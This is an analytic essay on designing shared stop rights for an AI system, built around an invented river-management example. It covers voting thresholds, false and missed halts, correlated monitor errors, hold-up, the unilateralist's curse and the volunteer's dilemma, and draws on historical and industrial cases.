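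Governments halted Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI makes and his platform X hosts, for a different reason. Users were getting it to produce fake sexual images of real people, including children. Trajano (2026), in *Grok*, describes Indonesia's block as the first direct intervention by a state against the chatbot. Malaysia followed within a day. Its regulator had already asked X for an explanation, but found that X's replies relied mainly on users reporting abuse and didn't address risks in the tool's design, according to the news agency Bernama. The Philippines treated the images as a cybercrime. Britain left Grok running while its regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened a formal investigation on January 12.

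All three governments said they would restore access once the companies complied with local law and introduced stronger safeguards. Malaysia lifted its block after X confirmed that the safeguards were in place, as Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) reports. Indonesia accepted a written commitment from X, but VOI's *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law, Komdigi Normalizes Grok* reports that the ministry would keep testing the company's measures and could stop access again. When the Philippines lifted its block is less clear. Dataconomy gives January 23, while Marketing-Interactive, reporting after Indonesia's decision, wrote only that the Philippines had indicated it might do so.

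From January 23 until February 1, Malaysia allowed Grok and Indonesia didn't. The companies could comply with both governments by serving users in Malaysia but not Indonesia. X also said it would block certain image functions only where they were illegal, according to a press report carried by LexisNexis. Anthropic might have been able to do something similar in June if the US order had covered only foreign countries. However, the order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, and an internet connection shows a user's approximate location but not their nationality.

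Halts that differ between countries can work badly without contradicting each other. Trajano warns that they may push harmful content towards places with weaker rules, and that users may find ways around the halts. Those are good reasons for neighbouring countries to coordinate.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how long such differences can last. Regulators grounded the aircraft after two crashes, in Indonesia and Ethiopia. The US regulator was the last of the world's main aviation authorities to act. Its order let planes already in the air continue to their "soonest planned landing", which avoided any dispute about how to halt a plane mid-flight. The US regulator was later the first of them to allow the aircraft back, after requiring changes to every plane. China waited about a year longer, and Chinese airlines didn't resume passenger flights with it until January 2023.

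During that year an airline could fly a 737 MAX from Chicago to Denver but not from Beijing to Shanghai. Flying one between the two countries would have required permission from both regulators. Even then, the two decisions didn't contradict each other, because the American one allowed the aircraft to fly but didn't require it to. The airline could obey both by using a different plane.

Letting each region decide for its own territory helps much less on the invented river, because all four regions depend on the same water. If the Delta clears the AI system to restart while the Gorge keeps its gates shut, the system may release water in the Delta, but the water won't have reached it.

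## How do extra stop-holders change the number of false and missed halts?

A false halt interrupts a system that was safe to run, and a missed halt is a failure to stop an unsafe one. If any holder can stop the system alone, adding holders makes false halts more common and missed halts rarer, because each new holder might notice a real danger or see one that isn't there. Requiring more holders to agree makes false halts rarer and missed halts more common. The size of these effects depends on how often the holders make mistakes and whether they can all see the same dangers.

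### The arithmetic for nine holders

Suppose for now that every holder acts in good faith and that their mistakes are independent, meaning that one holder's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Let p be the chance that a particular holder wrongly orders a stop during a month in which the system is safe. The chance that this holder doesn't is 1 − p, and the chance that none of the n holders does is (1 − p)^n. Under an independent stop rule one order is enough, so the chance of a false halt that month is:

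1 − (1 − p)^n

Under a threshold rule, a false halt takes at least k wrong orders. The chance of exactly j wrong orders is C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n − j), where C(n, j) is the number of different groups of j people that n holders can form. Adding up every case from k orders to n gives the chance of a false halt:

Σ (from j = k to n) C(n, j) p^j (1 − p)^(n − j)

For missed halts, let q be the chance that a holder notices a real danger and orders a stop. The system keeps running if fewer than k holders do so, which has this probability:

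Σ (from j = 0 to k − 1) C(n, j) q^j (1 − q)^(n − j)

In the invented river example, suppose each of the nine holders has a 1 percent chance of giving a false stop order in any month and a 60 percent chance of noticing a real danger.

| Rule | Chance of a false halt in a safe month | Chance of missing a real danger |
|---|---|---|
| One holder, acting alone | 1% | 40% |
| One-of-nine | 8.6% | 0.03% |
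| Two-of-nine | 0.34% | 0.38% |
| Three-of-nine | 0.008% | 2.5% |
| Five-of-nine | Almost zero | 26.7% |
| Nine-of-nine | Almost zero | 99.0% |

Under the one-of-nine rule, the river would have about one false halt a year. Requiring a second order would cut this to about one every 24 years, but would raise the share of real dangers missed from one in 3,800 to one in 260. Requiring a simple majority, five of nine, would raise that share to more than a quarter.

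Requiring two of nine holders to call for a halt also produces fewer false halts and fewer missed halts than relying on a single holder, so adding holders needn't increase false halts if the threshold rises too. *Human Fallibility and Economic Organization* (1985) argues that enough decision makers, suitably arranged, could decide perfectly however fallible each was, provided their decisions were better than random, and that only the cost of using so many prevents this.

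### When only two holders can see the danger

The table assumes that all nine holders have the same chance of noticing every danger, which is unlikely on a long river. Salt water moving up the Delta's channels may be obvious to the Delta's steward and the fishing villages' representative but invisible to everyone else.

Suppose these two each still have a 60 percent chance of noticing. The chance that at least one of them orders a stop is 1 − 0.4², or 84 percent, so one-of-nine still works fairly well. The chance that both do is 0.6², or 36 percent, so two-of-nine usually fails. Five-of-nine never catches the danger, and neither does three-of-nine. (These figures ignore the small chance that another holder happens to give a false order at the same time.)

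Requiring a second order therefore raises the chance of a missed halt from 16 to 64 percent. When everyone could see the danger, the same change raised it only from 0.03 to 0.38 percent. A threshold rule only counts orders, so the Uplands steward's silence has the same effect whether the steward has checked the Delta and found it safe or doesn't know what is happening there. People who know about a local danger can't stop the system unless there are enough of them to meet the threshold.

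Engineers face this limit when they use networks of sensors to detect a sudden change. *Efficient Byzantine Sequential Change Detection* (2016) analyses a voting rule for networks in which some sensors may send false data. For a given rate of false alarms, requiring more sensors to agree speeds up detection, because each sensor can then respond to weaker evidence. But this threshold can't exceed the number of sensors that the change affects, so choosing it well requires knowing that number in advance. The threshold must also exceed the number of corrupted sensors. On the river, if only two holders can see a danger and an impostor might be using a third holder's account, the threshold must be two.

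Another approach is to give some people's judgments more weight than others'. *Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) examines a rule that Nitzan and Paroush proved optimal in 1982 for experts who err independently and whose reliability is known. Each expert's vote gets a weight of log(r / (1 − r)), where r is the chance that the expert is right. An expert who is right 90 percent of the time gets a weight of about 2.2, one who is right 60 percent of the time gets about 0.4, and one who is right 50 percent of the time gets zero.

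By this logic, the Uplands steward's silence about salt in the Delta should carry no weight. But the same steward may be the best judge of the Uplands reservoir, so the weights would have to vary with the danger, and someone would have to set them before knowing what the danger was. A cruder rule would count only the holders placed to see a particular kind of danger, with a threshold of one of two for salt in the Delta, but it would work only for dangers people had already thought of.

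### How industrial shutdown systems vote

Automatic shutdown systems in chemical plants and oil platforms face the same trade-off. When sensors detect too much pressure in a pipe, for example, the system closes a valve. A sensor may fail to signal when it should, or signal when nothing is wrong. Engineers call an unnecessary shutdown a spurious trip. They name the voting rule by how many of the sensors must signal to trigger a shutdown, such as "one-out-of-two" or "two-out-of-three".

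*Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae* (Ye, 2020) gives general formulas for both kinds of failure. In the table below, u is the rate at which a sensor develops a hidden fault that keeps it silent, T is the time between tests, s is the rate at which a sensor gives false signals, and R is the average repair time. The formulas leave out faults that affect several sensors at once.

| Voting rule | Chance of failing to shut down when needed | Rate of false shutdowns |
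|---|---|---|
| One-out-of-one | uT / 2 | s |
| One-out-of-two | (uT)² / 3 | 2s |
| Two-out-of-two | uT | 2s²R |
| Two-out-of-three | (uT)² | 6s²R |

uT and sR are usually tiny, so squaring them makes them far smaller. Adding a second sensor that can shut the plant down alone makes a missed shutdown much less likely but doubles the rate of false ones. Requiring both sensors to signal nearly eliminates false shutdowns but doubles the chance of a missed one. Adding a third sensor and requiring any two to signal keeps both errors rare, because the plant can still shut down if one sensor fails to signal, and one false signal can't stop it.

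Lundteigen and Rausand's *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips* gives the general rule that a k-out-of-n system can tolerate n − k silent sensors and k − 1 false signals. On the river, a two-of-nine rule would tolerate seven silent holders but only one mistaken halt. The paper also observes that when any one element can trigger a shutdown, "the more safe, the more prone to spurious activations".

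IEC 61511, an international standard for plant shutdown systems, requires designers to specify the highest rate of false trips they will allow. Ye thinks safety engineers often ignore this because a false trip is supposed to leave the plant in a safe state. But people can make dangerous mistakes while restarting the plant, and too many false trips can lead operators to distrust the shutdown system and bypass it, which can cause missed halts later.

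Still, two-out-of-three voting works well partly because all three sensors measure the same pressure. It would make much less sense if each sensor were on a different pipe, and the river's regional stewards are closer to that situation.

### Mistakes that holders share

Requiring agreement also helps less when holders make the same mistakes. Engineers model this with a "beta factor", the share of failures that hit all the redundant parts at once. Ye notes that once two or more sensors must agree, independent false signals coincide so rarely that engineers can often ignore the possibility. The rate of false shutdowns is then roughly the beta factor multiplied by s.

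In the invented river example, suppose a tenth of each holder's 1 percent chance of a false order comes from a gauge they all share. When that gauge fails in a particular way, all nine holders order a stop. The chance of a false halt under the five-of-nine rule then rises from about one in 80 million to one in a thousand. Requiring more than five orders won't reduce that chance, because the gauge failure produces all nine.

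The rate of missed halts has a similar floor. If every holder's instruments look normal during one danger in ten, even one-of-nine will miss at least 10 percent of dangers, compared with 0.03 percent when mistakes were independent. A tenth holder with the same instruments would catch almost none of the dangers the others miss, but one who walks along the levee and looks at the water might catch many of them.

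This is a familiar objection to Condorcet's jury theorem, an eighteenth-century result about majority votes. If voters judge independently and are each more likely to be right than wrong, the majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. Dietrich and List, in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, argue that jurors don't judge independently, because they all see the same evidence. If that evidence is misleading, adding jurors won't correct the error. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* describes the theorem's optimistic conclusions as controversial and mentions rival results in which very large groups remain fallible.

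Stop-holders who rely on AI to monitor a system could easily make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested language models as judges and measured how often they erred together. Among ten judges, the average correlation between errors was 0.21, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means the errors coincide exactly. At that correlation, the ten judges provided roughly as much statistical evidence as 3.5 independent ones. This figure fits a standard formula, n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ), where n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. With the same correlation, nine AI monitors on the river would be equivalent to about 3.4 independent ones.

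Choosing better monitors may not help with this. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors are substantially more correlated among models that are individually accurate, and among those that share a developer or base architecture. Hossain and colleagues found even stronger dependence among the accurate frontier judges they tested, including judges from different providers. If all nine holders bought one of the best available monitors, they might have the same blind spots.

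### The unilateralist's curse

The false-halt formula also applies outside safety engineering. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) argue that when any member of a group can act alone, the group will act too often, even if every member cares only about the common good. For example, many people in nineteenth-century Australia could have released rabbits into the wild. In 1859 Thomas Austin released a few, thinking they could do little harm, and their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

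In their model, N agents each consider an initiative whose true value is V\*. Each agent's estimate is V\* plus a random error, and an agent goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If F is the cumulative distribution of the errors, the chance that one agent goes ahead with a harmful initiative is p = 1 − F(−V\*). The chance that at least one does is 1 − (1 − p)^N. This can happen even if no agent is biased, because the initiative goes ahead whenever the most optimistic agent's estimate is positive.

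Here p depends on how harmful the initiative is. Suppose the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. If V\* is −1, a single agent goes ahead about 16 percent of the time, at least one of four does so about half the time, and at least one of nine does so 79 percent of the time. If V\* is −3, the chance that any of nine agents goes ahead is only about 1 percent. Under an independent stop rule, most false halts should therefore be ones where stopping looked like a close call. An obviously disastrous halt is much less likely, though nine holders are still more likely to order one than a single holder is.

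The curse also affects people who can block something. If an initiative needs everybody's cooperation, the most pessimistic member can spoil it, which Bostrom and colleagues describe as the same problem "with merely the sign reversed". They mention the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto most resolutions. On the river, the holder most worried about the AI system decides under one-of-nine, the second most worried under two-of-nine, and the least worried under nine-of-nine, which is why requiring unanimity misses 99 percent of dangers.

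Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity", which asks people in this position to become less willing to act alone. One way to do this is to share information and reasoning before acting. This takes time, and people may still disagree afterwards.

Alternatively, each holder can demand stronger evidence before ordering a stop. A sensible bidder at an auction bids less because the winner has probably overestimated the item's value. Similarly, a holder can ask what a halt would be worth if everyone else had considered it and decided against it. In one version of the model, the estimated value needed to justify acting rises from 0 for a lone agent to 0.54 for two agents and 1 for four. Bostrom and colleagues doubt that people could often do this calculation, partly because value can seldom be expressed as a single comparable number.

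Agents can also keep their own opinions but leave the decision to a law, a vote or one chosen member. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, though groups are unlikely to adopt that rule. In a simulation with five agents, a majority vote did nearly as well as perfect knowledge. If the agents can't communicate, each can try to guess how a majority would vote. In 1974, American microbiologists decided as a group to pause recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety, which they did at the Asilomar conference the following year.

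These remedies can fail badly when some holders have evidence that others lack. The auction argument works because the other bidders have examined the same item. If the Delta's representative sees salt in the channels and the eight other holders stay silent, their silence matters only if they could have seen the salt too. A majority vote would fail for the same reason five-of-nine failed earlier. If there is time, talking to the other holders is the safest remedy here, because the representative can tell them about the salt.

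Another objection is historical. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have voted against leaking them. Bostrom and colleagues admit it isn't clear that their principle would have improved history overall, and *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum reply, uses this admission to argue against them.

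They reasonably answer that people may remember successful mavericks better than failed ones. They also suggest that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse brought them closer to the right amount of independent action. The remedy therefore depends on whether people are already too reluctant to act. The riders on the escalator near Boston clearly were, and a principle of greater caution about pressing the button would have made things worse.

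### Hierarchies and polyarchies

The structure of an organisation can have the same effect as a voting rule. People sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones, and the economists Sah and Stiglitz (1986) argue in *The Architecture of Economic Systems* that how an organisation arranges its decision makers affects how these errors combine. In a polyarchy, a project goes ahead as soon as any one unit approves it, while in a hierarchy every level must approve it. If the project is "halt this system", a polyarchy works like an independent stop rule and a hierarchy like unanimous consent.

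An organisation can therefore require near-unanimity without writing down a threshold. Suppose the river's fishers can't order a stop themselves. They have to convince their representative, who has to convince the steward, who has to convince the regulator, who has to convince the operator. If each of these four officials has a 60 percent chance of recognising the danger, the warning gets through only 13 percent of the time.

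It also gets through slowly. Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, compare these arrangements with a committee whose members all evaluate a project at once. A hierarchy is the slowest and a committee the fastest. A polyarchy falls between them because, in their model, a project that one unit rejects goes on to another until somebody accepts it. A hierarchy saves effort because senior people only examine what junior people have approved. That might justify the delay for a new factory, but water from the invented Uplands dam reaches the Gorge in four hours, which leaves little time for a slow halt.

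Their models assume that members can report only yes or no, because sharing and processing everyone's information takes too much effort. Stop-holders who can call one another and describe what they see may do better than the models predict.

### Choosing the threshold

The best threshold depends on how common real dangers are and how costly each kind of error is. Let d be the chance that the system is dangerous in a given month, a the cost of a false halt (including any harm that stopping does), and b the cost of a missed halt. Raising the threshold from k to k + 1 changes what happens only when exactly k holders order a stop. So k orders should be enough to halt the system if:

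d × (chance of exactly k orders in danger) × b > (1 − d) × (chance of exactly k orders when safe) × a

The best threshold is the smallest k for which this holds. If the holders are equally reliable and err independently, k orders are more likely in danger than in safety by a factor of:

(q / p)^k × ((1 − q) / (1 − p))^(n − k)

With the river's numbers, this factor is about 0.04 for one order, 6 for two and 940 for three. A single order, with the other eight holders silent, is evidence against danger, because more holders should have noticed a real danger that everyone could see.

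Suppose that one month in a hundred is dangerous. Letting any one of nine stop-holders halt the system is then best if a missed halt is more than about 2,300 times as harmful as a false one. Requiring two is best if it is between 16 and 2,300 times as harmful, and requiring three or more is best below that. The middle range is so wide that a rough estimate of the relative harm might be enough to choose a threshold.

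Sah and Stiglitz derive the same rule for committees that choose projects. They show that a larger committee needs a higher threshold, but the threshold should grow by less than the committee does. If a missed halt is 100 times as bad as a false one, the best threshold in the river example is two orders with nine holders and four with twenty. A threshold below a majority is best when holders are more likely to miss a danger than to raise a false alarm and missed halts matter more than false ones, even after accounting for how rare danger is.

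Correlated errors make the threshold harder to choose, because holders' errors may be more strongly correlated in dangerous months than in safe ones. For example, a storm might cut off everyone's gauges at once, while false alarms remain unrelated. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) extends the classical rule to this case for committees of equally reliable members. Finding the best threshold then requires five numbers: the two approval rates, the correlation in each state, and the ratio of losses.

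The answer changes far more when some holders can see the danger and others can't. If only two of the river's nine holders can see it, one-of-nine becomes better than two-of-nine once a missed halt is about 20 times as bad as a false one, instead of 2,300 times. Whoever sets the threshold therefore needs to know which holders can see which dangers, but a new kind of failure may be visible to people nobody thought to count.

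The other numbers may be just as hard to get. Sah and Stiglitz assume that the organisation knows how many projects are good and what each kind is worth. There is no reliable way to estimate d from the record of an AI system that has never had a disaster. If only one month in a thousand were dangerous, two-of-nine would be best for cost ratios from about 160 to 23,000, rather than from 16 to 2,300. Even p would take a long time to measure, since the nine holders together would give only about one false order a year. Drills could help estimate q, although people who expect a drill may be unusually alert.

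The harms from false and missed halts are also hard to compare, because the river has no single measure of success like the profit that Sah and Stiglitz's organisation maximises. A false halt might ruin the Plain's harvest, while a missed one might drown people in the Delta. Engineers can estimate how much grain would be lost and how many houses would flood, but the four regions would still have to agree on how to weigh one against the other.

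## Why might holders misuse a stop right, or fail to use it?

The calculations so far assume that holders act in good faith and order a stop whenever they notice a danger. In practice, some may order or threaten a halt for reasons unrelated to danger. Others may notice a danger and stay silent because they would lose something if the system stopped, or because they expect someone else to stop it.

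### Threatening a halt to get something else

Hold-up means using someone's dependence on you to demand better terms. A stop-holder can do this by threatening to halt the system unless someone grants an unrelated concession. In the invented river example, suppose a week without the AI system at planting time would cost the Plain's farmers $10 million and the Uplands $1 million. The Uplands steward wants the Plain to help pay for a new road, and hints that the system may need a safety check that week. Even if the road is useless to them, the farmers would be better off paying any amount under $10 million than losing the system for the week.

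The farmers might refuse to pay, doubting the steward's threat because a halt would cost the Uplands $1 million too. But a steward who bargains with the same farmers every year may accept one expensive halt to make later threats believable. If the farmers pay, no halt takes place, so a list of past halts would miss the most successful cases of hold-up.

The voting rule determines how many holders a wrongdoer has to win over. If any one of nine holders can halt the system, a trader who would profit from a power shortage needs to bribe only one of them, while an operator who wants to prevent a halt has to bribe all nine. If two must agree, the trader needs two holders and the operator needs eight, and if all nine must agree, the trader needs nine and the operator needs one. A threshold of two therefore makes it harder for a holder to extract concessions by threatening a halt, without making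 it much cheaper to bribe holders not to act. Two holders could still agree to support each other's threats.

It can be hard to tell hold-up from a reasonable condition. For example, when the US government lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models, its conditions concerned security, so they were related to the stated reason for the halt. But outsiders who haven't seen the order can't easily judge whether the danger justified those conditions.

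### When too many people can say no

In 1998 the legal scholar Michael Heller described the tragedy of the anticommons, in which so many people can exclude one another from a resource that it goes to waste. It is the reverse of the tragedy of the commons, in which too many people use a resource because nobody can exclude the others. Heller's main example was Moscow in the 1990s, where storefronts stood empty while traders sold goods from kiosks on the street.

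Buchanan and Yoon (2000), in *Symmetric Tragedies*, model this formally and show that the tragedies of the commons and the anticommons mirror each other in several respects. They think the anticommons helps explain a great deal of waste in modern regulatory bureaucracy. A simple version of their model shows why adding holders makes the problem worse.

Suppose each of n holders charges water users a fee for not halting the AI system on the invented river. Use falls in a straight line as the total fee P rises, from 1 when P is 0 to 0 when P is 1, so use is 1 − P. A holder who charges p collects p(1 − P). Raising p brings in more from each remaining user but drives some users away, and the two effects balance when p = 1 − P. If all n holders charge the same fee, then P = np, which gives:

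p = 1 / (n + 1), and use = 1 / (n + 1)

A single holder would cut use to a half and collect 0.25, while nine holders cut it to a tenth and collect 0.09 between them, so even the holders are worse off. Each holder ignores that raising their own fee drives away users who would also have paid the other eight.

The result depends on the nine setting their fees separately. If they could negotiate a joint fee, they would choose the same total as a single holder. They would also have less reason to charge high fees if their own regions needed the water. The model does not apply if the law bars holders from profiting from their stop rights, and such a ban seems a sensible minimum.

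Sawers (2010), in *Reevaluating the Evidence for Anticommons in Transition Russia*, argues that other causes better explain the Moscow kiosks. Credit was scarce, and a kiosk costs less to set up than a shop. Taxes, corruption and organised crime discouraged people from building larger businesses. If Sawers is right, the number of people who could say no isn't enough to show that they caused the waste.

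The political scientist George Tsebelis defines a veto player as a person or group whose agreement is needed to change a policy. In his theory, policy becomes harder to change as the number of veto players grows or their preferences move further apart. But adding a veto player whose preferences lie between those of existing ones makes no difference, because any change that satisfies the players at the extremes will also satisfy the new one.

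Under an independent stop rule, every holder on the invented river resembles a veto player, because the system keeps running only while all nine tolerate it. Suppose they disagree only about how full to keep the reservoirs. The Uplands steward wants them nearly full, and the Delta's representative wants them low so that more water reaches the sea. A tenth holder who wanted them half full would create little new conflict, but one who wanted them empty would leave fewer plans that everyone could accept.

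Vetoes make policies hard to change, which can be useful because it protects minorities and makes promises believable. Suppose the Uplands promises to share water with the Delta in a drought. The Delta has little reason to trust that promise if the Uplands can later persuade a majority to cancel the arrangement, but it may be willing to join if it can halt the system when the Uplands breaks its word. The same right also lets the Delta threaten a halt to get its way in an unrelated dispute, such as one over a road.

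### The liberum veto

The Polish-Lithuanian Commonwealth gave every member of its parliament, the Sejm, something close to a stop right, called the liberum veto. From the mid-seventeenth century until the late eighteenth, any deputy could end the current session by shouting "I stop the activity!" This also cancelled the laws that the session had already passed, so a deputy who objected to one tax could undo all of the session's other legislation.

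Deputies soon found that they could use this power against their rivals. In the eighteenth century, foreign states also bribed deputies to paralyse the Sejm, and they needed to bribe only one per session. During the thirty-year reign of Augustus III, only one session passed any laws.

Many historians regard the liberum veto as a major cause of the Commonwealth's decline. Others treat it more as a symptom, because great nobles controlled many deputies and powerful neighbours wanted the state weak. The veto also restrained the king, which was one of its attractions. Historians disagree about the motives of Władysław Siciński, who is usually credited with first using it, in 1652. Some have suggested he acted for the magnate Janusz Radziwiłł, but at least one found no evidence of this.

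Deputies in the Commonwealth could get around the veto by forming a confederation, which decided by majority. The Great Sejm of 1788–1792 did this and adopted a constitution in 1791 that abolished the liberum veto. Russia and Prussia took more of the country's territory in 1793, and with Austria they divided what was left in 1795. So nobody learned how the Commonwealth would have fared without the veto in peacetime.

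The episode is therefore weak evidence that stop rights ruin a state, but fairly good evidence that outsiders will exploit a stop right that is easy to use. It also combined features that could be kept separate in the invented river example. There, holders can order a halt to a single release, which gives them much less leverage than a right to stop everything and undo a month's work.

### Waiting for someone else

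Even if all nine holders on the invented river know that the system is dangerous, and any of them can stop it, they might still leave it running. Whoever orders the stop will face angry farmers and perhaps a lawsuit, while everyone benefits from it. Diekmann (1985) analysed this kind of situation in *Volunteer's Dilemma*, where everyone wants somebody to act but would rather somebody else did.

Let b be the benefit to each holder when the system stops and c the cost to anyone who orders the stop, with c smaller than b. A holder who acts receives b − c for certain. A holder who waits receives b if somebody else acts and nothing if nobody does. Now suppose each holder orders a stop with probability p. The chance that none of the other n − 1 holders acts is (1 − p)^(n − 1), so waiting is worth:

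b × (1 − (1 − p)^(n − 1))

If waiting were worth more than acting, everyone would wait, and if it were worth less, everyone would act. In a balanced mixture the two are equal, which means that:

(1 − p)^(n − 1) = c / b

Solving for 1 − p, the chance that one holder stays silent, gives (c / b)^(1 / (n − 1)). The chance that all n stay silent is this number raised to the power n:

(c / b)^(n / (n − 1))

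If ordering a stop costs a fifth of what it gains each holder, the results are:

| Holders | Chance that a given holder acts | Chance that nobody acts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% |
| 2 | 80% | 4% |
| 3 | 55% | 9% |
| 9 | 18% | 16% |

The chance that nobody acts rises towards 20 percent as the number of holders grows. With nine holders who have all seen the danger, nobody stops it about one time in six. In the earlier result, adding holders had the opposite effect. One-of-nine missed only 0.03 percent of dangers because nine people were watching.

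Experiments only partly support this prediction. In *Yes, I'll do it*, Kopányi-Peuker (2018) had 648 people in Amsterdam and Valencia play the game once. Everyone in a group received €10 if at least one member volunteered, but volunteering cost €5 or €8. For the €5 cost, the theory predicted that about 30 percent would volunteer in groups of three, under 5 percent in groups of fifteen and under 1 percent in groups of about a hundred. The actual figures were 31, 20 and 21 percent.

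Only about half the groups of three had a volunteer, while all sixteen of the larger groups had at least one. Kopányi-Peuker also describes experiments by Goeree and colleagues with groups of two to twelve. As those groups grew, each member volunteered less often, but the group was more likely to have at least one volunteer. Adding holders may therefore be less harmful than the formula suggests. Still, losing €5 isn't much like shutting down a region's water system and having to defend the decision in court.

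People may also wait too long before volunteering. In another experiment that Kopányi-Peuker cites, groups of three had two minutes in which one member could make an investment that would benefit all three. About 84 percent of the groups succeeded, but roughly two-thirds of those did so at the last moment, which could be too late on the invented river.

The evidence from real emergencies is just as mixed. In the escalator death near Boston, which Perez describes using the *Boston Globe*'s account, two riders briefly pulled at the trapped man and then moved on. The first call for help came after about twenty minutes. Some riders were evidently willing to help but didn't use the stop button. But a study of security footage from several countries found that at least one bystander intervened in nine out of ten public conflicts.

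Pilots often fail to use a stop even when the rules require it. When an approach to a runway is unstable, for example because the plane is too fast or too high, the pilot should go around, which means abandoning the landing and climbing away. Perez cites a 2017 Flight Safety Foundation report by Tzvetomir Blajev and William Curtis, which found that only about 3 percent of unstable approaches ended in a go-around. Pilots may continue because they expect to land safely, as they usually have before. Responsibility spread across a crowd can't explain the low rate, since a cockpit has a small crew with assigned duties. Airlines have responded with automated warnings that are difficult to ignore.

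### Reading other people's silence

A stop-holder who doesn't mind the burden of acting might still stay silent after thinking about what the others know. The economists Timothy Feddersen and Wolfgang Pesendorfer described this problem for juries in 1998. When a jury must be unanimous to convict, one juror's vote can change the verdict only if all the others vote guilty. A juror who thinks the defendant is innocent may therefore reason that, if this vote matters, the other eleven have seen something that points to guilt and are probably right, and so vote guilty too. If enough jurors think this way, requiring unanimity can convict more innocent people than a majority rule would.

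An independent stop rule also requires unanimity, because the system keeps running only if all nine holders stay silent. One holder's order makes a difference only when the other eight have given none. Suppose the error rates are those given earlier for the invented river, and one month in a hundred is dangerous. A holder who sees a warning sign and knows nothing about the others should put the chance of danger at 38 percent. If the holder learns that the other eight have looked and seen nothing, that estimate should fall to about 0.04 percent.

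A higher threshold can make holders more willing to order a stop. Under a two-of-nine rule, a holder's order matters only if exactly one other holder has also ordered a stop, and in that case the chance of danger is 6 percent. Under a three-of-nine rule, exactly two others must have done so, and the chance rises to 90 percent. Holders might therefore act on some dangers that a higher threshold would seem to miss, because they would no longer feel that ordering a stop meant overruling everyone else.

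As with the unilateralist's curse, discounting your own evidence makes sense only if the others could also see the danger and were willing to act on it. If all nine holders reason like the juror, each may see a warning and keep quiet, so their silence is not evidence that the system is safe.

People do reason this way in laboratory experiments. *An Experimental Study of Jury Decision Rules* (2000) tested groups of three and six. Under a unanimity rule, many participants voted for the equivalent of conviction even when their private information pointed to innocence. Individual votes fitted the theory well, but group decisions fitted it less closely.

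Holders might solve the problem by talking to each other. *In Defense of Unanimous Jury Verdicts* responds to Feddersen and Pesendorfer with models in which jurors can communicate and trials can end without a verdict. But the voting rule can affect whether people talk. In *Judging the Jury Vote* (Chen 2002), Feddersen says that unanimity seems to encourage discussion less than some people had thought.

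### Remedies that work against each other

The easiest way to encourage honest halts is to reduce the personal risk of ordering one. The law could protect stop-holders who act in good faith from lawsuits or dismissal. Perez notes that US workers have a narrower protection of this kind, which lets them refuse work they reasonably believe would kill or seriously injure them.

In the volunteer's dilemma, suppose protection reduces a holder's loss from ordering a stop from 20 percent of the stop's benefit to 5 percent. With nine holders, the chance that nobody acts falls from 16 percent to 3 percent. But protection also encourages people to act on weaker evidence. A lone holder finds a stop worthwhile when their estimate of the probability of danger exceeds the ratio of loss to benefit, so the same protection lowers that threshold from 20 percent to 5 percent. It also helps people who use hold-up,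 because they can claim to have acted in good faith.

Penalties have the opposite effect. Suppose a holder must pay a fine f whenever a halt proves unnecessary. Ordering a stop is then worthwhile only if x is greater than (c + f) / (b + f). If c is a fifth of b and f is half of b, the holder needs to be 47 percent sure of danger, compared with 20 percent without the fine. Fining only dishonest halts could still deter honest holders, because courts can't always tell the difference and an honest holder might lose.

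Penalties may not deter every abuser either. Perez quotes a 1933 British railway rule book, under which the alarm handle carried a warning of a £5 penalty for improper use. Misusing a railway alarm is still an offence, yet Greater Anglia, which runs trains in eastern England, counted 219 malicious activations in 2018. They caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay, or about 19 minutes each. It can also be hard to prove who set off a public alarm. The river's nine holders would be easier to identify, unless someone forged their orders.

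Another way to prevent misuse is to make a stop harder to find, but that also makes it harder to use in an emergency. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its escalator stop buttons because it feared that pranksters would press them and make riders fall. It ordered prominent signs only after clothing caught in an escalator and strangled a rider. Boston's authority began reminding people about the buttons after the death there in 2026. When the same escalator trapped another rider that July, someone stopped it within about two minutes, though one quick response doesn't prove that the campaign worked.

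As with false trips in industrial plants, too many groundless halts can lead people to distrust real warnings. At a DuPont chemical plant in Texas in 2014, alarms correctly showed high pressure in the equipment, but staff blamed a familiar problem with condensed liquid in the pipes. The actual cause was a toxic chemical, and its release killed four workers. If the river's stewards regularly halted the AI system to win arguments about roads, the other holders might dismiss a real warning as another bargaining move.

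Requiring holders to publish their reasons would make hold-up riskier. The Uplands steward would have to name a danger that engineers could check, and repeated claims about faults that nobody could find would look suspicious. But the requirement could also discourage someone who has noticed something odd and can't yet say what it means, such as a fisher who knows that the water tastes wrong but has no measurement. Letting holders give their reasons after the halt would help, as long as the first explanation could be as modest as "the water tastes salty".

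The volunteer's dilemma also has an outcome in which exactly one person acts. The river's holders could reach this outcome by taking turns on duty, while everyone kept the right to order a stop. The person on duty would then have no excuse for waiting. But the other eight might pay less attention, and people are bad at staying alert when a system rarely needs them. Punishing the person on duty for failing to act would encourage unnecessary halts, for the same reason that protection does. It might also make that person what legal scholars call a "liability sponge", someone who takes the blame for a system they had little control over.

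Making halts less harmful should help with both failures. If the operator's staff can run the dams well by hand for a week, the Uplands steward's threat becomes much weaker. An honest holder also has less reason to fear ordering a stop, because a mistake would no longer make the farmers miss their planting season. Holders would probably order more unnecessary halts, but each one would do less damage. The operator would have to keep enough trained staff to run the dams by hand, even in years when nobody needed them.

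## What standing should regional stewards and community representatives have?

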